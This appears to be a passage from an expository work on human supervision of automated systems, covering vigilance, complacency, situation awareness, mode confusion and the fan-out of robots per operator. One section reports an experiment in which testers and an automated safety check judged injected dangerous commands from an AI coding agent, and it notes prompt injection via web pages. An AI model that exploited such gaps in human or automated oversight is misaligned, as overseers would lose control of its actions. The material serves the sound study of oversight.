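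Mind wandering may be the main reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked people to find a T among L shapes. On a quarter of the displays, they then asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. The 60 people in the analysis each searched 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the effect of target rarity on accuracy, and adding rarity to the statistical model often improved the model very little.

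Dewis and colleagues were surprised by this. They think rarity causes misses partly by making minds wander and partly directly. The questions may have pulled people's attention back to the task, in which case the experiment underestimated the problem. But the evidence that mind wandering caused the misses is indirect, because the researchers controlled only how rare the targets were and relied on people to report their own mind wandering.

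A stricter criterion does not explain everything that Dewis and colleagues found. It should reduce false alarms, but people in their experiment raised more of them when their minds wandered. However, mind wandering should also lower measured sensitivity, and the pooled studies found no reliable drop when targets were rare, though a small drop could have gone undetected. The most likely explanation is that people do not expect a target and also sometimes fail to look. Supervisors have more freedom not to look, because they do not have to respond while the machine runs as usual, whereas participants in these experiments had to respond after every display.

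### Approving an AI agent's commands

Software companies now face the same problem with AI agents, which act on a computer for their users. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has an agent that can edit files and run commands. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve an action before taking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use this approval step.

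A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a separate program that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

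As a second check, people would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, about 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. The commands that the automated check missed were therefore harder than average for people too. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if people and the machine failed independently, would underestimate the share of dangerous commands that both missed.

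People also caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and do not track individuals over time. Sessions with many prompts may also have differed in other ways. Because time on the task and experience of harmless prompts increase together, the experiment cannot separate a vigilance decrement from growing complacency.

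Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of these permission prompts. Most commands are presumably safe, so someone who read each one carefully might approve just as many. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work. A plan is easier to have an opinion about, and users may reject one because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. Still, it shows that they will say no when the question seems worth their attention.

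Many users also set the system to run commands without asking them. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These choices apply to every future command, so they are a more thorough form of unchecked reliance than clicking through a single prompt.

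The 13.6% figure doesn't carry over directly to on-the-loop supervision, because the testers were in the loop. Each prompt stopped the agent until they answered and drew their attention to a particular action. Someone watching an agent run freely gets no such cue. But dozens of prompts also train people to click automatically, and someone on the loop could spend the same effort on the few actions that look risky. It is unclear which arrangement would catch more problems.

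The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own customers' data is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic was promoting a product that replaces these prompts with its automated check, and it chose the dangerous commands that the testers and the check had to judge. Its article does not include false-alarm rates for either, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from a better ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones and how much from a greater readiness to block.

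These limits weaken the exact percentages more than the comparison. A gap of 800 to 6 is too large to be explained by chance, and the testers' low rate is consistent with the experiments on rare targets. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the developer Simon Willison accepted that having people approve every few steps will not make an agent safe. His agreement is useful because he is outside the company and doubted its separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, which he wanted independently confirmed. He also pointed out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

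### When checking less is the right choice

An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and will miss some signals even if they divide it in the best possible way. To show that the operator was complacent, one has to show that they looked less often than they should have. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Moray and Inagaki object that people who call an operator complacent are blaming the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

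How often someone should look depends on what a check costs and what it can save. Suppose a check always finds a failure if there is one, and always prevents the loss. It is then worth making if

cost of the check < chance of failure × loss prevented

The pharmacist's machine prints a wrong label once in 10,000 times. Suppose each check takes 1 unit of her time, perhaps a few seconds. If a wrong label causes a loss of 5,000 units, a check saves 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 units on average, and she should skip it. If a wrong label causes a loss of 1,000,000 units, a check saves 100 units on average, and she should read every label. She breaks even when the loss is 10,000 units.

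A pharmacist who skips the labels on cheap vitamins and reads every label on a heart drug may therefore be dividing her time sensibly. She will miss errors on the vitamin labels, and an experimenter who counted only her misses would call her complacent. It is fair to criticize experiments, including the 1993 one, for inferring complacency from detection rates alone.

Optimal checking does not easily explain the 1993 result, though. By the formula, people whose automation consistently missed nearly half of all malfunctions had the most reason to check. People whose automation varied in reliability had less reason, because it missed fewer on average. Yet they caught about four-fifths of the malfunctions their automation missed, while people with constant automation, including those with the least reliable kind, caught about a third. Changing reliability could justify some extra checking, because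 each check also shows how well the automation is currently working, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

Bagheri and Jamieson tested the objection more directly in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with data on what people had done. In their model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best pattern, which supports the charge of complacency. But they became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Whether they were complacent depends on the penalties built into the model, and the best pattern for this simulation may not be the best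 elsewhere.

The formula also works only if the person knows the chance of failure, and the pharmacist has to estimate it from the labels she has read. After a month in which all 4,000 labels were correct, she can be 95% confident only that the machine makes fewer than about one mistake in 1,300. At one in 1,300, a check would be worth making even against the smaller loss of 5,000 units. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 correct labels, or 150 working days. She would also have to read them properly, because she would count any wrong label she skimmed past as correct. A software update could also make the whole record out of date.

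Real checks sometimes miss the failure, so the saving has to be multiplied by the chance that the check catches it. If the pharmacist caught wrong labels at the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 13.6%, a check would be worthwhile only against losses above about 73,500 units. At 5%, the threshold would be 200,000. Poor checking makes further checking less worthwhile, so someone who has begun to skim has more reason to stop checking altogether. Even a poor check can be worthwhile against the largest losses, since at 13.6% it saves an average of 136 units when the loss is 10,000,000.

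The answer changes again when other people bear the loss. Suppose that a wrong label causes 1,000,000 units of harm, of which 5,000 fall on the pharmacist, as a reprimand or lost pay, and the rest on the patient. A perfect check uses 1 unit and saves her 0.5 on average, so each time she skips it she gains an average of half a unit and her patients lose 99.5. Checking rarely is then optimal for the supervisor but far from optimal for everyone together. Moray and Inagaki's objection may clear her of misjudging her own interests, but it gives her patients no reassurance about their safety.

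An employer can widen the gap by paying her per bottle, which makes each check cost her more, or narrow it by giving her time to read. Penalties could also narrow it. In this example, each check would be worthwhile for her only if her own share of the loss exceeded 10,000 units. That assumes she can check as carefully as she chooses, which research on vigilance gives reason to doubt.

Airline pilots have more reason than most supervisors to stay alert, because they are on board the aircraft. Someone who supervises a vehicle from an office may lose their job if it crashes, but not their life. Anthropic's testers had even less to lose, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would harm nobody they knew. Reading a command carefully also took effort, so some of their approvals may reflect indifference more than an inability to spot danger. Many people who approve a machine's decisions about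 strangers are in a similar position.

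## Situation awareness and what passive monitoring does to it

A supervisor who cares about the outcome and never looks away from the screen can still miss a failure, because reading a display correctly is different from understanding what it means. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, made this distinction in a 1988 definition of situation awareness that the National Academies still use. The definition has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

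### Three levels on one screen

Suppose an operator at a waterworks supervises software that runs the pumps for a 600-cubic-metre storage tank. The screen shows 300 cubic metres an hour flowing in, 240 flowing out, and a level of 70%. Each figure is within its normal range, so no alarm sounds. The level was also 70% an hour ago.

Perception means reading these figures correctly and remembering the earlier one. Comprehension means realising that they can't all be right. The tank should be gaining 60 cubic metres an hour, a tenth of its capacity, so the level should now be 80%. Perhaps the gauge has stuck, a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking. Projection means working out what happens next in each case. If the gauge stuck an hour ago, the tank has 120 cubic metres of room left and will overflow in two hours. The software will not prevent this, because it uses the same gauge to decide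 when to slow the pumps.

An operator who checks every figure once a minute could miss all of this. Mackworth's observers only had to see a pointer jump, but this operator has to wonder why a number has stayed the same. That takes a mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets a person interpret what they see. The screen doesn't show the most important fact here, that the software depends on the gauge.

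Someone who understands a system very well can also lose vigilance. An engineer who designed the pumps may overlook a warning light after two hours of watching. A break should help the engineer, but it will not teach the first operator how the software controls the pumps.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what a person overseeing an AI system needs to be aware of, including the system's surroundings, its internal state and outputs, the risks, and the available interventions and their likely consequences. Few of these are figures someone can simply read. Its framework treats monitoring as signal detection, but a steady 70% is evidence only to someone who can interpret it.

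People find it harder to build mental models of systems that learn from data. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that such systems have no distinct rules for a user to study, so people have to infer from experience what the system can and cannot do, and they often get it wrong. If the system keeps learning, even a correct mental model goes out of date, possibly without the user knowing.

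Accident records show errors at all three levels. In 1995 Endsley classified accidents from US investigation reports published between 1989 and 1992, and Gawron (2019) reproduces the list in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*. Of the 14 accidents, 12 involved an error of perception, 7 an error of comprehension and 2 an error of projection. In one, an aircraft ran out of fuel after its crew failed to project how much time they had left. In another, an aircraft crashed on take-off in icing conditions, and Endsley attributed the captain's error to a missing or poor mental model. These counts probably understate problems with comprehension, because when a pilot missed a reading, the accident could not show whether the pilot would have understood it.

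### The experiment by Endsley and Kiris

Automation can damage comprehension even when perception survives. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five levels of automation:

| Level | Who decides |
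|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing a recommendation |
| Consensual | The program, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The program, unless the person vetoes it |
| Full automation | The program alone |

In the consensual arrangement, the expert system acts only if the person agrees (human in the loop), while in the monitored one it acts unless the person intervenes (human on the loop). At some point the expert system failed, and everyone had to make decisions without it.

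People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand. They also had lower situation awareness. They knew the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Keeping more control over the decisions reduced this loss of awareness.

This slowness is the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people are worse at detecting and correcting failures after monitoring an automated task than after doing it themselves. Wilson and colleagues observe that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with a loop of information rather than a loop of control. A supervisor can therefore have full power to intervene and still be out of the loop in their sense.

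The task was simple, and the main harm was delay. A few extra seconds usually don't matter to a person planning a route, but they do to a driver heading for a concrete barrier. The experiment also made the failure obvious, so it measured how well people understood the situation once they knew they had to act, not whether they would have noticed a silent failure.

### Weak monitoring, poor feedback and passive processing

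Endsley and Kiris name three ways automation could lower situation awareness, one of which is weak monitoring due to fading vigilance or complacency. In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents that aviation staff had reported to a confidential safety programme. According to Gawron, failure to monitor was clearly the main problem, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

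Automation can also change the feedback people receive. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley separates intentional changes from unintentional ones. A designer might remove a reading on purpose because the machine now handles it, or might replace a lever with a button without realising that the operator used to feel trouble through the lever.

In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control. Slides on the NASA engineering academy's website give the accident as an example of complacency, because the crew failed to monitor engine thrust. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the real fault was missing feedback. A human co-pilot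 who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have mentioned it, whereas the autopilot made the same corrections silently. Norman's account explains more, because it identifies something that would have drawn the crew's attention to the engine. However, the instruments did show the loss of thrust, so better monitoring could also have caught it.

The remaining cause is the shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare the options and work out how they differ, but when a program chooses, the same person can take in the same facts without using them. Memory research suggests a plausible mechanism. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed in 1978 that people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them.

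Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely explanation of their result. If people had stopped looking, or if the display had not shown them something, they should have known fewer of the basic facts, but they didn't. This argument by elimination is good, but the experiment did not observe how people processed the information. It also used short laboratory sessions, which gave complacency little time to develop, so weak monitoring may matter more in real jobs.

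*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites similar reports that software developers who review the work of AI agents become "cognitively distant" from code they did not write and struggle to find and fix even simple problems in it. These are mostly developers' own accounts, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

Later experiments support the general pattern but complicate it. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) used a simulated chemical plant, simple enough for students to run, to study the kind of control that future nuclear reactors might need. They compared four levels of automation, from manual to fully automatic. More automation improved performance in normal conditions but worsened awareness and performance when something failed. Manual operators performed more consistently across the two conditions.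 An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, with 101 psychology students, had found no such differences in awareness. The researchers suspected that the students had too little training, and too many adjustments to make, to become properly aware of the plant in any condition.

It also matters which part of the task the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation. People recovered worse from failures if the machine had been carrying out the actions. But when the machine selected among the options, their workload was lower and their awareness was higher. The second result is hard to explain by passive processing, because choosing is the kind of active thought that should maintain awareness.

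Active work may help a person understand a situation while also using up the attention they need to follow it, which would reconcile the findings. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, their awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. Giving supervisors more to do should therefore help only up to a point, and the work has to concern the thing they are supervising, since a waterworks operator learns nothing about the tank by filling in timesheets.

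### Mode confusion

Many automated systems have modes, settings that determine how the machine behaves or responds to instructions. Mode confusion occurs when the operator misjudges which mode the system is in. For example, a driver might think lane-centring is on when only cruise control is. The car then holds its speed as expected but drifts out of its lane.

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Its pilots could use the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The display showed a descent of 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and one of 3,300 feet a minute as −33. In a 2000 talk, Endsley listed the crash as a possible mode error, in which the crew meant to enter 3.3 degrees but entered 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft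 would have come down nearly four times as fast as intended.

Gawron gives a different account, taken from a 1996 article in *Aerospace America*. In it, over-reliance on automation left the pilot flying at low speed and low power toward rising ground, and the flight controls then prevented him from raising the nose because the aircraft would have stalled. The accounts suggest different remedies, a clearer display if the crew chose the wrong mode and more checking if they trusted the automation too much. Both could have contributed, because even after a wrong entry, anyone who checked the altimeter against the plan would have seen the fast descent.

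Mode confusion is mainly a failure of comprehension. A pilot can read a number correctly and misunderstand what it refers to. Mode confusion also impairs projection, because a person who is wrong about the mode will expect the wrong behaviour from the machine. It can affect even people who are busy and engaged, including those who have just given the machine an instruction.

A supervisor is especially likely to lose track of a machine's mode when it changes by itself or because of a small accidental input. The Eastern crew in 1972 believed that the autopilot was still holding their altitude. The crew of Korean Airlines flight 007 may have made a similar mistake. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly.

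### Measuring what a supervisor knows

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. At the waterworks, the researcher might ask what the tank level is (perception), whether the readings are consistent (comprehension) and when the tank will be full (projection). The score is the share of answers that match the state of the simulation.

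Freezing tests memory as well as awareness, and operators who can check a gauge whenever they like have little reason to memorise it. Freezing also can't be used to test pilots in real flight. A related method leaves the display visible and times the answers, since someone who is following events should find the answer faster. With both methods, the questions can alert people to what the researcher considers important.

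Self-rating is easier, because a person can do it after a real shift. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they could supply. The usual formula is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator who controls the pumps by hand rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 5, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. After the waterworks automates the pumps, the same operator rates understanding at 5 again, demand at 2 and supply at 4, for a score of 5 − (2 − 4) = 7. Automation can therefore raise the score by making the job easier, without improving the operator's knowledge.

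Endsley compared objective and subjective measures of situation awareness in a 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies. The two correlated very poorly, according to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, which gives several possible reasons. People rarely receive feedback on how much they knew, and some overestimate their abilities. They sample information selectively and can't easily account for information they never saw. Outcomes are also a poor guide, because misunderstanding a situation often has no bad consequences. If a colleague happens to turn off the pumps, an operator who never noticed the stuck gauge will still be satisfied with their own awareness.

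The correlation may be poor partly because of the measures themselves. A formula that mixes understanding with workload is unlikely to match a test of knowledge closely, and asking only a few questions in each freeze gives a noisy score. People may therefore judge their own awareness somewhat better than the correlation suggests, but it would still be unwise to treat a supervisor's confidence as evidence that they know what is going on.

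### Knowing when to look harder

People who notice that their situation awareness is poor often act to protect themselves. For example, a driver who feels unsure of the traffic slows down and looks around. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* argues that automation weakens this protection because it lowers people's awareness, and they remain bad at telling when their awareness is low.

As evidence, Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported increased complacency. The figures come from *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 103 users recruited mostly through online Tesla communities. The researchers asked them to describe the systems' benefits and risks, and one researcher sorted the answers into themes. Better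 awareness came up in 47 interviews and complacency in 46.

These numbers do not show how many drivers held both views. The two groups add up to 93, so among 103 drivers they might not overlap at all. Some of the other 56 drivers may also have thought Autopilot improved their awareness but not mentioned it. The volunteers were also unusual, as 91% were men and 30% were engineers. The interviews show that both beliefs are common among enthusiasts, but not that any particular driver held contradictory beliefs.

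At least one driver described both sides. He said that on Autopilot he spent a lot of time looking at other drivers and counting how many were on their phones, and that he had probably trusted the system too much at first, until he hit something like road debris and realised that he was not a passenger. Someone who counts phones may be more aware of nearby drivers but less aware of the road surface, and might naturally remember watching the other drivers as good awareness.

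Automation can improve awareness. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers of automated cars noticed more of their surroundings than manual drivers did if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects, and less if they took up other activities. Endsley suggests that awareness varies more under automation, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Supervisors have difficulty telling when their own awareness is better or worse.

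Suppose the correlation between how aware an operator feels and how aware they are is 0.2, and both follow a bell curve. If the operator looks harder during the fifth of the shift when they feel least sure of the situation, they would cover only about 28% of the time when their awareness is in its lowest fifth, compared with 20% if they chose moments at random. The real figure for any supervisor is unknown, partly because a correlation found by comparing different people doesn't show how well one person can tell their own moments of low awareness from their moments of high awareness.

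Supervisors would do better to rely on external signs than on how confident they feel. Roadworks, a recent software update, or two readings that should move together but don't are all reasons to look harder. This works only for trouble that someone has already learned to recognise. Reliable automation also encourages a habit of relaxing, which works against it. Nordhoff and colleagues found that drivers became more relaxed with Autopilot as it proved reliable, whereas many said they had to watch the unfinished Full Self-Driving Beta constantly. One counted 43 times he had to disengage it in an 11-mile round trip. Unreliable automation prompted drivers to pay attention, but it also gave them more work and stress. Endsley calls the general pattern the "automation conundrum", in which supervisors tend to become less aware as automation improves.

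### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

After an accident, investigators often write that the crew lost situation awareness. In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that this renames the error without explaining it. For example, an investigator might say a crew flew into a mountain because they had lost awareness of it, then cite the crash as evidence of the lost awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel called situation awareness a "folk model", a label that feels like an explanation, fits almost any accident and can't be proved wrong.

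Dekker also objects to judging people by what investigators learned later. In his view, "lost awareness" describes the gap between what the crew knew and what the investigator now knows mattered. At the time, the mountain was one of many things the crew could have been thinking about. Their actions probably made sense given what they could see, and an investigator who stops at the label never asks why they did.

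Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, and that one can be good when the other is poor, as when a pilot understands a situation fully but chooses badly, or misunderstands it and is lucky. Claims about awareness can therefore be tested, because a researcher could measure awareness before a failure and find that it does not predict the failure. They also argued that the concept helps people choose a remedy, since a person who misunderstands a situation needs different help from one who understands it but has too much to do.

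There is moderate evidence that situation awareness predicts performance. The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where it did. Such a count is weak evidence because it favours statistically significant results, which makes the link look stronger than it is. A larger synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association with task performance. A moderate association suggests that the concept is not empty and that awareness is not just another name for performance, which would make the association nearly perfect.

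The circularity objection applies to classifications made after the fact, including Endsley's own list of 14 accidents, because she knew how each one had ended when she decided which level of awareness had failed. An experiment avoids this problem if it measures understanding separately from how long people take to decide after a failure. But a researcher who freezes a simulation to question people still has to choose the questions in advance, and may leave out the one that matters for a failure nobody foresaw.

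For accident investigators, the useful part of the objection is practical. They could write "the operator lost awareness of the tank level" about any overflow. It is more useful to report that the gauge stuck at 70%, that the screen didn't show that the software relied on it, and that nobody had told the operator, because the waterworks could change each of these.

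## Supervising many systems or processes at once

A waterworks usually has more than one tank. Suppose the operator with the stuck gauge has twelve, each on its own screen, and looks at every screen for five seconds in turn. A full round takes a minute, so each tank goes unwatched for 55 seconds at a time. If a pipe bursts and the operator has to notice within 20 seconds, they will look at the right screen soon enough in only about 42% of cases, however alert they are and however well they understand the tanks. With four tanks, no screen goes unwatched for more than 15 seconds, so the operator always looks in time.

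Supervising several systems is therefore demanding in itself, because attention given to one is taken from the others. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed malfunctions when manual work competed for their attention. As the National Academies point out, tasks are often automated to let people do other things, so this competition for attention is usually planned.

Failures are more frequent when one person supervises more systems. If 20 machines each fail dangerously once every 1,000 hours, one of them fails about every 50 hours, so their supervisor has more reason to expect trouble than someone supervising a single machine. But the supervisor also has to find out which of the 20 is failing, and most supervisors rely on alarms for that.

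### Alarms and narrowed attention

An alarm directs people's attention to a problem, but it can also keep them from looking elsewhere. Under pressure, people tend to concentrate on a few sources of information and stop taking in the rest. Psychologists call this attentional narrowing, and it helps when people concentrate on the right sources. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew concentrated on a faulty landing-gear light and did not monitor the plane's altitude.

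Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a larger case, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a pump failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, so the reactor lost coolant. Hundreds of alarms and warnings came in a very short time. The operators coped by focusing on several wrong explanations and ignoring some information that didn't fit. Their actions made the problem worse, and part of the core melted.

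Narrowed attention and missing information were both causes. The control room had no indication that the valve was open and no instrument that showed the coolant level in the core. Operators who spread their attention more widely might have doubted their explanation sooner, but they would still have lacked the two facts they most needed.

Narrowed attention does the most harm when several systems share a cause of failure. If one of twelve pumps stops because their shared power supply is failing, the other eleven may stop too, and the operator should check them sooner than usual. Becoming absorbed in the first pump delays those checks. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. A second failure that occurs while the operator is dealing with the first can easily be all four.

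### The fan-out model

Engineers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Together they give the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

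attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

The number of robots that one person can run, called the fan-out, is 1 divided by that share, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out, or the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. After attending to the first robot, the person has 120 seconds for the others, which is enough for four, and returns to the first just as it needs help. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is close to one.

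A person who comes back to a robot after two minutes has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has changed. If rebuilding that awareness adds 30 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3, even though the robots are as capable as before. Olsen and Goodrich also expect the effort per robot to rise as the team grows, because the person has more robots to keep in mind. A fan-out calculated from tests with a single robot will therefore probably be too high.

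Interaction time is hard to measure directly because it includes thinking, and an observer can't tell whether a person staring at a screen is planning or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood get around this by measuring the fan-out and calculating the interaction time from it. For example, researchers can give people more robots than they can handle and record the average number working effectively at any moment. If that average is four and the neglect time is 120 seconds, the formula implies that each interaction takes 120 ÷ (4 − 1) = 40 seconds, including the thinking.

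Neglect time is also difficult to measure. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before a robot had stopped making progress, for instance because they could see it heading into a dead end. They add that someone who distrusts a robot will step in much sooner. A complacent supervisor would presumably step in later. An engineer who measured neglect time from that supervisor's behaviour would conclude that the supervisor could handle more robots, even though the supervisor was already paying too little attention to the current ones.

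### Waiting and simultaneous failures

A person supervising five robots can keep up only if every robot needs help on schedule. If one interaction takes 90 seconds instead of 30, each of the other four robots waits a minute for its turn.

In practice, the timings vary. If they vary at random around the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds, as gaps between phone calls do, a standard queueing model can be used to estimate the delays. Under this model, a person with five robots is idle about 20% of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits an average of 37 seconds before the person turns to it. At least two robots need the person at once more than half the time. With three robots, the average wait is 14 seconds, but it rises to 48 seconds if rebuilding awareness doubles the length of each interaction.

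Whether a 37-second wait matters depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a robot that stops when it meets a rock or a tree, so a wait only delays its work. The driver of the lane-centring car had five seconds before the car reached the barrier. Fan-out measures how much work a person can get from a team of machines, and a level that is efficient for robots that stop could be disastrous for cars that keep moving.

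The difference between output and safety may also explain a seemingly contrary result in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, which reports that the largest team a person could manage was always at least as big as the formula predicts. Someone who is idle for a fifth of the time can get more done with a sixth robot. In the example above, an employer who looks only at output would add the sixth robot because the average number at work would rise from 3.2 to 3.5, but the average wait would also rise, from 37 to 54 seconds.

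Later versions of the formula account for waiting and for switching between robots. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model and report that it is more accurate than the usual ones, which rely on neglect time.

The queueing calculation also assumes that robots need help independently of each other. When a hailstorm hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai driverless taxis pulled over at the same time. Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote assistant who spent several hours moving between the cars on her screens, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. If 30 cars stop at once and one assistant spends two minutes on each, the last car waits 58 minutes. Averages from ordinary days do not show this risk. The Beijing cars had already pulled over by themselves, so a slow response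 was less dangerous than it would have been for moving cars.

### Experiments with missiles, cars and drones

The number of robots per operator varies widely in real teams, from one robot run by two or three people to 12 or 16 robots run by one. In 2004, Cummings and Guerlain tested the upper end of that range with simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time, with a new target appearing every two or four minutes. Each combination of missile number and pace had 13 or 14 people. Cummings and colleagues report that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at either pace. They also cite studies of air traffic control in which performance declined significantly when people monitored and gave high-level instructions to more than 16 aircraft.

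The operators did not steer the missiles, so even high-level supervision has a limit. Cummings and colleagues caution that the results are narrow and don't apply to every kind of operation. The results also don't show that 12 missiles is a safe number to supervise. Performance got worse somewhere between 12 and 16, but someone supervising 12, or even 8, might already miss more than an employer could accept.

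Some vehicles are also harder to watch than others. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared a simulated driverless car with a simulated drone. Eighteen students and research staff watched the vehicle travel for about ten seconds and heard an alert, then up to three other vehicles converged on it. Threats could come from 8 positions around the car, or from 14 at three heights around the drone. When people relied only on the screens, they rated their situation awareness at an average of 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. They also rated the drone as more work.

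The drone's lower score had more to do with demand than with understanding. The rating technique subtracts demand from the score, and higher demand lowered the drone's result by 5.6 points. Lower understanding took off another 2.1, while higher ratings for supply of attention added back 2.4. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the drone was harder to watch than that people knew less about what was happening. Participants also supervised only one vehicle at a time, and an alert told them when to look, so the experiment can't show how many they could have supervised. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that someone who can supervise six cars can also supervise six drones.

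### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxi companies have far more vehicles per person than the missile experiment did. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars each, though fewer are presumably on the road at any moment. The fleet had grown to 3,500 by June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), so the ratio may have changed. Pony.ai aimed for 30 vehicles per assistant by the end of 2025. Wong cites a much lower estimate from Goldman Sachs of six vehicles per remote worker now and 26 by 2035. The figures may count different staff, since remote work at these companies ranges from advising a car at a road closure to calling a passenger about lost earphones.

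In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its assistants do not continuously monitor the cars. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request for advice. An available assistant usually answers within seconds, and the software can reject the answer. Most of the time the software resolves the uncertainty before the answer arrives.

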